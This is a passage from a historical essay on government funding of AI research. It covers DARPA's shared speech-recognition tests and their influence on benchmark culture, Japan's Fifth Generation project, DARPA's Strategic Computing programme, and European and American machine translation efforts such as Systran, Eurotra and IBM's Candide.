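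Carnegie Mellon was already trying statistical methods before the first contest in 1987. Reddy writes in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* that his group had been exploring speech recognition for any speaker since 1980, and had tried both hand-built knowledge and statistical learning. The group demonstrated its own statistical system, Sphinx, in 1987. The tests probably settled an argument already under way inside the laboratories.

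### From naval questions to telephone calls

The first widely used test, Resource Management, consisted of 109 people reading out questions and commands for a naval database, such as a request to list all cruisers. It had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), a review by a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reports that the best error rate fell from roughly 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent in about four years. Those figures depend on a simple grammar that limited which words could follow each word, leaving the program about 60 to choose from on average. Without the grammar, any of the 1,000 words could come next, and the error rate was 17 per cent.

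Wayne wanted to replace the Resource Management test with something harder. His summary of the work in 1991, *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, describes a second test, the Air Travel Information System. Volunteers asked for flight information in their own words, and a hidden person interpreted their requests because computers could not yet do so. DARPA used the recordings, with data from a real airline guide, to test both transcription and understanding. People making up questions as they speak hesitate and change their minds, which people reading from a script rarely do.

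In the newspaper test, speakers again read aloud, but with a much larger vocabulary. The first version used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and later ones added other business publications and removed the limit on vocabulary. By 1995 the best system, which had a vocabulary of 65,000 words, had an error rate of 6.6 per cent with a good microphone close to the speaker's mouth and about 24 per cent with a cheap microphone.

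For telephone speech, researchers used Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers who had agreed to talk about a set topic such as credit cards. A system that was among the best at newspaper sentences got about 67 per cent of the words wrong on these calls. By 1996 the best systems got about 43 per cent wrong.

| Test | Best machine error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resource Management, with grammar (1991) | 3.6% | 0.1% |
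| Business news, close microphone (1995) | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone (1995) | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Switchboard telephone calls (1996) | 43% | 4% |

Lippmann warns that his figures make the machines look better than they were, because he took the best system on each test and no single system did that well on all of them. Some of the human figures also look better than they should. The business news figures come from a majority vote among three listeners, and the Resource Management figure comes from a single listener who missed 3 words out of 2,561. But the gap is too large for any of this to change the conclusion that machines made at least ten times as many mistakes as people.

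An experiment by Mitch Weintraub helps explain why telephone calls were so much harder. He had people hold a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The recogniser got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the original conversation and 28.8 per cent in the reading. So the loose way people talk accounted for nearly half the errors.

The Switchboard result also shows that a good score on one test may be a poor guide to performance on the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions support conclusions only about material of the same kind, and newspaper sentences read into a good microphone are very different from a phone call about credit cards. DARPA sensibly responded by introducing a harder test when systems did well on the old one. But this also meant that DARPA chose the whole field's next hard problem every few years. An official from the National Security Agency had an obvious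 interest in telephone conversations.

### What DARPA added

DARPA did not invent statistical speech recognition. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s, and IBM's speech group under Fred Jelinek developed statistical methods with the company's own money. The group called its programs self-organising systems because they learned from data what other researchers wrote by hand. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, quote the remark, usually credited to Jelinek, that recognition got better "every time I fire a linguist". IBM was not among the ten groups DARPA funded for speech work in 1991.

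DARPA has an earlier claim to statistical speech recognition, because Baker built Dragon in its 1970s programme. Dragon was the first system to use a Markov model to understand connected speech. But the programme then rewarded Harpy, which dropped the probabilities. The open goals of 1971 had left room for the statistical approach, but pursuing the targets led researchers to abandon part of it.

Faster computers also mattered. John Makhoul, who helped build the winning system at Bolt Beranek and Newman, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering". They did so partly because computers were too slow, and digital data too scarce, to estimate so many probabilities. Both problems were easing by 1987 regardless of what DARPA did. IBM and AT&T had the money and commercial reasons to continue the work, so statistical recognition would very likely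 have prevailed eventually.

The tests made statistical methods win sooner, and in public, because DARPA's entrants had to explain their methods, while a company with good results could keep its own secret. The programme also gave universities the recordings and text that statistical methods need, which few could have afforded on their own. The business news collection came with more than 300 million words of text for estimating which words follow which, and the Switchboard material grew from about 2 hours of speech to 240. Wayne could also show his superiors falling error rates each year. Funding for speech and language research continued almost without a break for three decades, even though DARPA had dropped the subject in 1976.

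Nobody can say by how many years DARPA's shared tests sped up speech recognition. Without them, IBM and AT&T might have produced dictation software almost as early through their own research. But it would have taken much longer to develop a large group of university researchers who could build on each other's systems. Those researchers later staffed the companies.

### Why researchers complained and then joined

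Many researchers disliked the tests at first, and critics called them "bake-offs". Liberman remembers one colleague comparing them to first grade, where the teacher says exactly what to do and then tests the class over and over. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought measurement could no more make speech recognition work than it could turn water into gasoline.

Researchers came to accept the tests because they were useful. After changing a program, they could run it on the shared data and find out the same day whether the change helped. Liberman says that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

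He also explains that groups joined without being paid because taking part was the way to get the data and to learn how other systems worked from the people who knew most about speech recognition. AT&T took part voluntarily, and Wayne wrote in 1991 that it greatly enriched the programme. DARPA was funding ten groups at once in 1991, among them universities, large companies and Dragon, the firm that Baker had founded. A group could lose a round and stay in the programme, which conflicts with part of Koch and Peterson's description, in which the winner of each competition got the grant.

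DARPA paid for ten groups and the recordings, and it also influenced the work of laboratories it never funded. This is very good value for a funder.

### Did the tests lead to deep learning?

Koch and Peterson think the tests changed far more than speech recognition. In their account, AI before the 1980s was split into rival schools that could not agree on what made a good theory. DARPA funded the leading laboratories without asking for much evidence, and researchers relied on impressive demonstrations. The shared tests replaced all this with a single measure, a program's accuracy on new data, and DARPA rather than the researchers chose the tasks.

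Some researchers argue that shared tests worked well in the 1990s and 2000s, when scores were not all that counted. Journal editors wanted theory as well as scores, and papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Several families of methods competed, and some were easy to explain.

In 2012 a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, by more than ten percentage points. Neural networks with many layers improved steadily with more data and computing power, far more than other methods did. They are also very hard to explain and expensive to train, but these drawbacks mattered little in a field that judged work by accuracy. The safest way for a young researcher to get published was to improve the leading method slightly. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, comparing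 it to a farm that grows a single crop, which is productive but carries some risk.

One study of the tests draws on archives, old editorials and interviews with 45 people, including the DARPA and NIST officials who introduced the tests and researchers at Google, Apple and Microsoft. It also includes a search of 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, for words linked to five approaches. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

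The paper counts show convincingly that the field narrowed, but not that the tests caused it. The data begin in 1993, six years after the first contest, so they can't be compared with the period before the tests, and there is no similar field without tests to serve as a comparison. Neural networks were also out of fashion for much of the 1990s and 2000s under the same system of testing. The change around 2012 was in the supply of data and fast graphics chips. Deep learning's results were so much better that it might have taken over any field where results mattered at all.

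I find the argument about explainability more persuasive than the one about deep learning's victory, since accuracy tests gave researchers no reason to give up even a little accuracy for a program that people could understand. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the paper, describes a "symbiosis" in which tests rewarded deep learning, and researchers had little but tests to judge deep learning by because it was opaque. This claim is more careful and fits the evidence better.

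Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language processing researchers about changes in their field for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Older professors fondly remembered "patient money" from DARPA that came without deliverables. They described a small community in which everybody knew each other and a good demonstration was enough. Several said this changed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, well after Wayne's first contest. One singled out Anthony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, for demanding yearly measurements.

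The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good. Some said the tests deprived ideas of support if they did not score well straight away, as with neural networks before 2011. On this view, the tests held back deep learning before they helped it, which complicates the simple version of Koch and Peterson's account. Others said that shared tests brought people together and got rid of methods that were elegant but did not work. Many still thought tests were necessary, but nearly all thought they were increasingly insufficient.

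Interviews like these are good evidence of what researchers value and resent, but weaker evidence of what happened. The team found some interviewees on the recommendation of others, more than two thirds worked at universities, and ChatGPT came out just as the interviews began. Memories of patient funding are also somewhat unreliable, because DARPA had been asking the main AI laboratories for interim reports and tangible results since the early 1970s.

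Some people who accept the criticisms still want to keep the tests. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* grants that the tests reinforce social biases and favour big companies, but treats their success in driving progress as undeniable. Church and Liberman make the related point that researchers had no good way to tell whether neural networks were a good idea until shared tests gave them one.

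### Companies take over

In 2017 companies provided all the funding for the annual Jelinek speech and language workshop for the first time. Researchers had made the technology good enough for companies to sell, which made it harder to argue that the government still needed to get the industry started. Companies could also spend far more than a typical grant provided, though they spent mostly on products and less on speculative work. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Ken Church, who used to run language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that "NIST no longer matters".

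Some of the commercial technology came fairly directly from public money. From 2003 DARPA funded Personal Assistant that Learns, a programme to build a software assistant for office workers. Alspector and Dietterich trace Apple's Siri to this programme through a start-up that some of the programme's researchers helped found. They wrote in 2020, with DARPA's support, that deep learning systems already matched people at identifying spoken words.

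In 2026 speech recognition is an ordinary part of phones, meeting software and AI assistants. Companies decide what to improve next and largely decide which test scores the public hears about. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) reports that many prominent benchmarks claim to measure general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and mathematics, and concludes that they work more as marketing than as measurement. Pierce made much the same complaint about speech researchers in 1969, and DARPA answered it by giving the scoring to a body with no commercial interest in the results.

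## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American and European responses

While DARPA was starting its speech tests, it was also running Strategic Computing, a much larger programme. Congress had funded it partly out of fear of Japan, where the Ministry of International Trade and Industry had begun a ten-year project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer. Britain and the European Communities soon started their own programmes. Within a few years, governments on three continents were funding machines that could reason with human knowledge, an idea they had taken largely from one another.

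### What Japan tried to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry called its project Fifth Generation Computer Systems. Engineers distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, such as vacuum tubes and transistors, but the fifth was also meant to differ in its ability to reason from stored knowledge, translate between languages and hold a conversation. Officials also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan exploited foreign research without contributing its own, so they promised to share the results with researchers abroad.

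The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), a central laboratory, ran it with around 100 young engineers from its partners, the big Japanese computer makers.

ICOT bet on logic programming. In most programming languages a person writes down the steps that the computer should take. In logic programming the person writes facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps. Suppose a program contains two facts and one rule:

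- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chie.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Someone asks a computer who Chie's grandparent is, and the computer has a rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent. It looks for a parent of Chie and finds Ben, then looks for a parent of Ben and finds Aiko. Nobody had to write step-by-step instructions for finding grandparents, and the same rule can also find Aiko's grandchildren.

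Robert Kowalski of Imperial College London, who helped invent the field, gave two reasons for the project's choice of logic programming in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 2009), an essay he wrote while the project was under way. Logic programming was useful for databases and software specification as well as AI, and it suited computers with many processors working in parallel. If three rules could lead to an answer, three processors could try them at the same time.

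Parallel logic programs are hard to run because different parts of a rule share unknowns. In the example, the processor looking for X's child and the one looking for Chie's parent have to find the same person for Y. ICOT's researchers used a version of logic programming in which each rule starts with a test. Once a rule passes, the computer commits to it and never goes back to try the others. This made parallel programs much easier to run, but it removed the automatic search through alternatives that had made logic programming attractive for reasoning. Programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves.

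ICOT first built machines that processed one line of reasoning at a time, then the Parallel Inference Machines, which processed many at once. Ueda, who designed the language on which ICOT based its own, describes the technical goal in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) as a systematic set of methods for handling knowledge on parallel computers. That goal was much narrower than building a computer that could translate and converse.

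By that narrower standard the project did fairly well. In 1992 its leaders held a workshop to evaluate it. Uchida and Fuchi write in *Preface*, the introduction to the proceedings, that the team had solved most of the technical problems and completed a prototype. They also released the software free of charge. The foreign researchers who gave their opinions had all worked with ICOT, so they were not the most critical judges available. *Biography Summary*, a short biography of the ICOT research director Koichi Furukawa, also says the project finished "successfully" in 1992.

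The project failed commercially because ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people had a reason to buy a special one for logic programs. Researchers later wrote a compiler that translated ICOT's language into C, a standard programming language, so that programs written in it could run on ordinary machines.

### How Japan helped DARPA get its money

The best account of the American response is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but withdrew its funding before Roland and Shiman had finished, and they never got full access to the agency's records. They relied heavily on interviews and on papers that former officials had kept in their attics and garages.

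In the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its plans, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed a large increase in computer research. He thought tight budgets in the 1970s had left universities with more good people and ideas than they could fund. Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, liked the proposal but needed an argument to persuade Congress.

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan was about to dominate AI, as it had other American inventions. Many computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously. One senior congressional aide told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to look at what the Japanese had done to the American car industry, and suggested that DARPA spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting for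 the first year of its Strategic Computing program.

Cooper and Kahn, who had visited Japan, did not share this alarm. They thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the law in December 1983.

American companies were also worried, and in 1983 a group of them opened a shared research laboratory, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Congress eased antitrust law the next year to reduce the legal risk of such cooperation. DARPA's programme was one of several American responses, and some of the others would have gone ahead without it.

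### Chips at the bottom, weapons at the top

Kahn pictured Strategic Computing as a pyramid. Better chips would lead to faster computers with many processors, which would run AI programs that could see, reason, and understand speech and written language. He was reluctant to promise particular products, and compared demands for such promises to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

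Cooper thought nobody in Washington would pay for a general program of computer science research. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he understood that research was uncertain, but also that DARPA would have to make specific promises to get a bigger computing budget. The final plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), tied the research to three military applications, one for each service. The army would get a driverless scout vehicle. The air force would get the Pilot's Associate, programs to monitor the aircraft, assess threats and revise the mission. The navy would get a battle management system to help commanders predict what the enemy might do and plan a response.

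The applications were supposed to show researchers what the lower layers had to achieve. But engineers had to start designing them before the new chips, computers and AI programs existed, so they could either wait for breakthroughs or use what they could already buy. Roland and Shiman think the plan never explained how to combine the layers.

### Expert systems

All three applications depended on expert systems, programs that imitate the judgement of a human specialist in a narrow subject. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Programmers get the rules by interviewing specialists. Two rules for diagnosing a car might be:

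- If the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
- If the battery is flat and it is less than a year old, check the alternator.

The inference engine can start with what the driver has noticed and follow the rules to a conclusion. It can also start with a possible cause, such as a faulty alternator, and work backwards to find which questions to ask. This is very similar to logic programming, but the people who built expert systems cared less about the reasoning method than about how much knowledge the program contained.

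Feigenbaum had led the team that built what many regard as the first expert system, the chemistry program that Lighthill had singled out for praise. By the early 1980s expert systems were making money. From 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by the middle of the decade the company estimated that the system was saving it $40 million a year.

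DARPA wanted to go from rule-based systems with about 2,000 rules, applied at 50 to 100 a second, to systems with 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Faster computers could provide the speed, but people still had to write the rules. Writing the 475 rules of a well-known 1970s medical system had taken 20 person-years, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years.

DARPA therefore also paid for general-purpose software that would make it much quicker to build an expert system on any subject. It chose two young companies near Stanford, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge. Feigenbaum, the most prominent person warning Congress about Japan, had helped to found both, so he had a stake in the companies that DARPA picked for a central part of its answer. Congress and DARPA were both relying on the judgement of the same small group of enthusiasts. This doesn't mean that Feigenbaum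 was wrong or that the choice was improper, since few people knew more about expert systems.

### What the money bought

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, on top of its normal computing budget. The program never produced the general machine intelligence DARPA had promised, though some of its parts worked well.

The general-purpose expert system software failed. Teknowledge delivered its product late and could not adapt it to the military applications, although researchers used it to model the Pilot's Associate. IntelliCorp improved its existing product but could not combine all the features it promised. After its head of research left in October 1987, each researcher worked on one piece and nobody made the pieces fit together. Both companies survived by building custom systems for one client at a time, work that DARPA had hoped the general-purpose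 software would make unnecessary.

Some of the custom systems were useful. By 1987 the navy's Pacific headquarters was routinely using an expert system to track which ships were ready for duty, and it could do in ninety minutes what took the staff about fifteen hours. Carnegie Mellon researchers built another system for the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson. They had no security clearance, so they designed it around made-up data, and the navy removed the real information each time it sent the software back to them.

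The most impressive claim is for DART, a logistics program the military used to plan transport during the 1991 Gulf War. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, repeats their statement that DART saved more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. It also quotes a bigger claim by DARPA's director at the time, that DART had paid back thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within months. He had an obvious reason to say so, and the reviewer points out that the savings may mostly reflect how expensive the war was or how bad the old planning methods were. But even a much smaller saving would make DART a good investment.

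The speech recognition researchers exceeded their numerical targets, but the driverless vehicle fell well short because computers could not interpret camera images nearly well enough.

The results in computer hardware were also mixed. DARPA paid for several parallel computers, including the Connection Machine, which the start-up Thinking Machines built. The company sold about 125 of them, roughly 90 per cent to non-commercial buyers, and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. The machines were very hard to program, and many seem to have sat idle. Even so, they showed that a computer with thousands of simple processors could work.

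### The cuts

Strategic Computing's funding fell well before its managers lost faith in expert systems. In the winter of 1985-86 Congress cut military research and passed a law to shrink the budget deficit, and DARPA's leaders protected weapons projects at the expense of computing. The administration had requested $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986. About $104 million remained after the cuts and after DARPA set aside $12 million that Congress had reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

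The cuts hit parallel computing hardest, reducing its budget from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within months. Stephen Squires, who managed the programme, protected prototype construction, which lost less than 4 per cent of its funding. He cut the rest of the programme, including general software and programming tools, by 86 per cent, which helps explain why people found the new machines so hard to use.

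The AI budget fell much less, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and recovered the next year, so a shortage of money cannot explain what happened to expert systems.

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the computing office in the autumn of 1987. He had recently written an encyclopedia article arguing that AI had no general principles that applied across subjects. He thought expert systems worked because clever programmers had tailored them to narrow tasks, so a general-purpose one was probably impossible. Lighthill had made a similar argument in 1973, when he said that AI was not really a single field.

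Schwartz summoned the project leaders one by one to a hotel dining hall, where each had to stand at the far end and justify his funding within fifteen minutes. He let the Teknowledge and IntelliCorp contracts continue with less money, but told both companies to expect no more funding for their general-purpose software after the contracts ended.

His timing also reflected the market. Several companies had been selling Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language. By 1988 they had sold perhaps 7,000, and new general-purpose workstations were already replacing them. The investors behind many AI start-ups were also losing patience.

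Schwartz seems to have been right about general-purpose expert systems. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project, wrote that nobody yet knew how to make rule-based systems much bigger without making them unintelligible. Feigenbaum later conceded that the first generation had been narrow and brittle. Expert systems did not recover even though computers became far faster than DARPA had planned, which is the best evidence that computing power was not the main obstacle. Schwartz's cuts therefore probably delayed expert systems very little.

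### Britain and the European Communities

Britain learned about Japan's plans more directly than the United States did. Japan invited Britain to join the project, and in October 1981 a group of British officials, academics and business people went to Japan to explore the offer and attend the Fifth Generation conference. The struggling British computer maker ICL had recently been negotiating with Fujitsu, and those talks suggested that the two countries could cooperate only in a few specific areas.

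The British government decided to run its own programme instead. The Alvey Programme, from 1984 to 1990, supported research in information technology, including what people then called knowledge engineering, which meant getting human knowledge into programs such as expert systems. It reversed much of the decline in British AI research that followed Lighthill's report. Nobody had solved the problems Lighthill described, and the recovery happened mostly because Japan had made AI look important to industry.

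The European Commission's ESPRIT programme (European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology) paid companies and universities in different countries to work together on chips, software, office systems and factory automation as well as AI. Its main purpose was to help European companies compete with American and Japanese ones, so it focused much less on building intelligent machines than the other programmes did. It probably affected which organisations worked together more than which AI capabilities researchers pursued.

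### Were they failures?

People who defend these programmes usually point to the researchers they trained and the progress they made in parallel computing.

The American and Japanese programmes did train people. Conrad Bock, who joined IntelliCorp straight from a master's course, told Roland and Shiman that the DARPA work gave him the equivalent of a doctorate. ICOT's engineers got years of research experience that few companies would have offered them. But training is a weak defence of the Japanese project, which cost $417 million and employed about 100 engineers, or more than $4 million per engineer. Although much of the money went on machines, a scholarship scheme could have trained far more people. The engineers would also have learned something if they had stayed with their companies and worked on ordinary computers.

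Parallel computing is better evidence of public funders' influence, especially for the American programme. *ARPA and SCI* calls this part of Strategic Computing a big success, because its projects proved that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of weak processors, and because many later designs seem to descend from them. Squires and others also carried the work into a later programme for scientific supercomputers. A company might eventually have shown that such machines were viable, but demand for them came overwhelmingly from governments and universities, so DARPA probably brought them forward by some years.

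ICOT's case is weaker because its parallel computers were built around logic programming, which few people took up, so there was little use for the machines. ICOT's research on parallel languages did add to computer science, but the ministry had not funded the project for that purpose.

### Could better forecasting have helped?

Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe mostly reacted to each other and to the same few successes in AI. The Japanese adopted logic programming from Europe. The Americans used Japan's confidence to win support for a programme whose leaders thought Japan was on the wrong track, and the British and Europeans saw both the Japanese and American programmes. Their agreement that reasoning machines were within reach was therefore weaker evidence than four separate studies would have been.

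Kahn, at least, would have asked for more money whatever Japan did, and he would have spent it on many of the same things. Fear of Japan probably affected the size of the American programme more than its content. It had a bigger effect in Britain, because AI had little other support in government there.

One mistake, building special-purpose machines, was fairly easy to foresee. If a special machine runs a certain kind of program ten times faster than an ordinary computer of the same price, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years, the ordinary one will catch up in less than seven years unless the special one improves just as quickly. Makers of ordinary computers can spread the cost of improvements over a huge number of customers, and ICOT had hardly any.

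At least one prominent expert, Frederick Brooks, made roughly this forecast at the time. Brooks had led the software work for one of IBM's most important computers, and he sat on a Defense Department panel that reported on Strategic Computing in December 1984. He recommended cheap "super microcomputers", which the market was already improving on its own. He and another member, Robert Everett, also doubted that AI was ready for the promised applications. But the panel published their objections deep in a generally favourable report, a year after the programme had begun. DARPA had little reason to act on the forecast, because Cooper had already persuaded Congress to support something else.

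It was hard to predict which kinds of AI would work. DARPA had dropped speech recognition in 1976, but it became one of the most successful parts of the agency's Strategic Computing programme. Researchers were especially hopeful about computer vision in 1982, after a new theory of how to interpret images, but vision fell furthest short. Expert systems had the best commercial record of the three when the programme began.

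*ARPA and SCI* concludes that an agency of DARPA's size usually cannot make a technology work before its time, and does better to look for technologies that are becoming practical and push those. This is sensible advice, but Kahn thought he was following it when he proposed Strategic Computing. He believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready, and he was right about some of them. A funder who can't tell in advance which technologies are ready can still pay for small trials of several and see which ones improve. That approach would have been hard to combine with three finished weapons systems and a ten-year timetable, but Congress probably would not have funded the program without them.

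## Machine translation into English and between European languages

American agencies largely stopped paying for machine translation after the ALPAC report. The European Commission and DARPA later funded it on a large scale. The Commission had to publish documents in all the official languages of the European Communities, so it needed translation between many pairs of languages. DARPA funded it for soldiers and intelligence analysts who wanted to read foreign material in English.

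### The Commission buys Systran

The European Communities began in the 1950s with four official languages. Three more countries joined in 1973, and English became one of the main working languages. Rolling, a Commission official, recalls in *The Emergence of MT in Europe* (1997) that the institutions had to hire several hundred extra translators and began to look for alternatives. He writes that European companies didn't think machine translation would be profitable.

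The Commission compared two existing systems. TITUS, from the French textile industry, could handle only restricted sentences and vocabulary, and it did not finish the evaluation. That left Systran, a rule-based system from a small American company, which the US Air Force had supported for years. In 1976 the company delivered an English-French version with about 30,000 lines of code and a 6,000-entry dictionary. In *Changes and improvements to the European Commission's Systran MT system 1976/84*, Wheeler (1984) called those figures laughably small by later standards but thought Systran was the best system available.

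The Commission then spent decades extending SYSTRAN. According to *SYSTRAN at the Commission of the European Communities* (Pigott, 1989), 35 people were working on twelve versions by 1989. Six translated from English, four from French and two from German. Only two of the twelve translated into English. By 2001 the system covered 18 language pairs.

This is a fairly clear case of steering. The Commission paid to adapt a program that another government had supported for its own purposes to languages such as Dutch and Portuguese. No other customer had much reason to pay for a French-to-Dutch version, so that version would probably have come much later without the Commission.

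### Eurotra

European linguists complained that the Commission was relying on an American system when Europe had plenty of linguists of its own. The Commission responded with Eurotra, a research project to build a better system. The Commission brought together about thirty universities and research centres in 1975, but the member states did not approve the programme until November 1982, and most of the work could not start until the autumn of 1985. The estimated budget was 27 million ECU (the European currency unit, a forerunner of the euro), according to European Commission (1986) documents. The Communities paid 16 million and national governments paid the rest.

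Eurotra's official goal was a "machine translation system of advanced design", with a working prototype that industry could develop further. Arnold, des Tombe and Krauwer all worked on the project, and in *MT in the 1970s and 1980s* (2007) they recall the aim as high-quality translation with no human help.

Eurotra used a rule-based design meant to limit the work of adding a language. Each language's national team wrote one grammar and one general dictionary for it. Each direction of translation, such as Greek to Danish, also needed a separate module with a bilingual dictionary and translation rules. By the end, the project covered nine languages, which required nine grammars and 72 modules (9 × 8). A tenth language would have needed one more grammar and 18 more modules.

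*EUROTRA, History and Results* (Maegaard, 1995) reports that the teams wrote grammars for all nine languages and modules for about half of the language pairs. The project had more than 200 researchers at its peak.

People who knew Eurotra disagree about what it produced. Maegaard, whose Danish centre took part, writes that it ended with a prototype. Rolling writes that it never produced even an experimental system that anyone could evaluate, while the cheaper approach of adapting Systran was highly successful. Oakley (1995), in *To Do the Right Thing for the Wrong Reason*, a review of the programme, agrees with Rolling that nobody built the operational prototype. Oakley had less reason to take sides than Maegaard or Rolling, who both had an interest in the answer, and his account fits the official goal best.

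Eurotra led to one useful product. Maegaard's centre used its technology to build PaTrans, which translated only chemical patents, and only from English into Danish. A translation company had used PaTrans since May 1994 and was saving 60 to 75 per cent of its translator costs. But the builders had to adapt the grammar to patents.

Oakley blames the choice of participants for much of the failure. National governments picked academic institutes they already funded, and the researchers treated Eurotra as a chance to study language. They put a lot of effort into grammar but almost none into measuring performance or collecting text, and they neglected tools for human translators. Oakley guessed that a more modest project, a good translator's workbench, might have doubled the Commission's output and saved 50 million ECU a year, nearly twice Eurotra's estimated budget, though that figure is very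 rough.

He still thinks the programme was worthwhile because it created a community of language researchers in every member state and led several governments that had ignored the subject to take it seriously. Most of these researchers trained in hand-written rules, which another method was about to overtake. Oakley suspected that more money would only have created more people with a stake in the old approach.

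### Candide and the tests of the early 1990s

In 1991 DARPA started a translation programme with three competing projects, all translating into English. Pangloss, from three American universities, translated from Spanish using linguistic knowledge and help from a human user. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, translated from Japanese using both statistics and linguistics. IBM's Candide translated from French almost entirely by statistics.

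Candide used the same formula as statistical speech recognition, P(F | E) × P(E), with a French sentence F in place of the recording and an English sentence E in place of the spoken words. The first factor favours English sentences with the right meaning, and the second favours sentences that read well.

IBM estimated the first factor from 2.2 million pairs of matching sentences, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994, *The Candide System for Machine Translation*). The program starts with no information about which words correspond. Suppose it has only two pairs of phrases, "red wine" with "vin rouge" and "red car" with "voiture rouge". "Rouge" appears alongside "red" twice and "vin" only once, so the program raises the probability that "red" becomes "rouge". That leaves "vin" as the most likely partner for "wine", and further passes through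 the data strengthen both links. The second factor then corrects the word order, since people rarely write "wine red". The real calculation took fifteen workstations about ten days.

DARPA's judges scored translations from 0 to 1 for fluency, meaning whether the result read like good English, and adequacy, meaning how much of the original information it kept. Berger and colleagues compared Candide with Systran, which some people considered the best commercial system in the world:

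| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide produced smoother English but lost more of the meaning. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the next test, in January 1994, which included 13 systems already in regular use. A commercial program called XLT beat Candide on fluency, adequacy and a comprehension test. Pangloss came last of the Spanish systems on all three measures. Lingstat had the best comprehension score of the Japanese systems but came last on fluency and adequacy. After three years of testing, DARPA had evidence that a program could learn much of what linguists had spent years writing down, but not good evidence that statistical translation was the best method.

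DARPA's choice of what to measure also affected what researchers worked on. At first, its evaluators tested both the systems alone and people translating with their help. In 1993, translators using Candide's tool took about 63 per cent of the time they needed without it. But these results depended heavily on the translator's skill and the screen design, so DARPA stopped counting them. This made sense for comparing translation programs, but it gave researchers no credit for helping human translators, which ALPAC had recommended and Eurotra had neglected.

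IBM began its work on statistical translation before DARPA's programme existed, since its Candide project was already in its fifth year in 1994. IBM also chose the language. It used French, which was of little military interest to DARPA, because Canada had already paid people to translate its parliament's debates.

### The 1999 workshop

Statistical translation could easily have stalled after IBM's Candide project. By 1994 two of the company's leading researchers, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, had left for Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm. At the end of the decade the only large, long-term translation project anywhere was Verbmobil, a German programme for translating spoken conversations on a few topics.

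In the summer of 1999 a team met at Johns Hopkins University to build statistical translation software that anyone could use. One member, John Lafferty, had worked on Candide. *Statistical Machine Translation* (Al-Onaizan, Curin and colleagues, 1999) describes the resulting free toolkit, Egypt. It included GIZA, a program that learned which words correspond in a text and its translation, and Cairo, which displayed these links on screen. Another team member, Franz Josef Och, extended GIZA into GIZA++, which he also released for free.

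The workshop was part of an annual series, later named after Fred Jelinek, that had some government support every year until 2017. It was probably a very good use of a small amount of public money. IBM had published the mathematics, but without the workshop, a university group that wanted to try it would have had to write all the software from scratch.

### TIDES and BLEU

DARPA's next translation programme was TIDES (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization), managed by Charles Wayne, who had organised DARPA's speech tests. In his 2002 talk *Human Language Technology*, Wayne said the goal was to let English speakers find and interpret critical information in any language. The programme concentrated on Chinese and Arabic, and sped up its work on Arabic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DARPA's influence is clearest in the work on Arabic, because companies had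 much less reason to hurry with that language.

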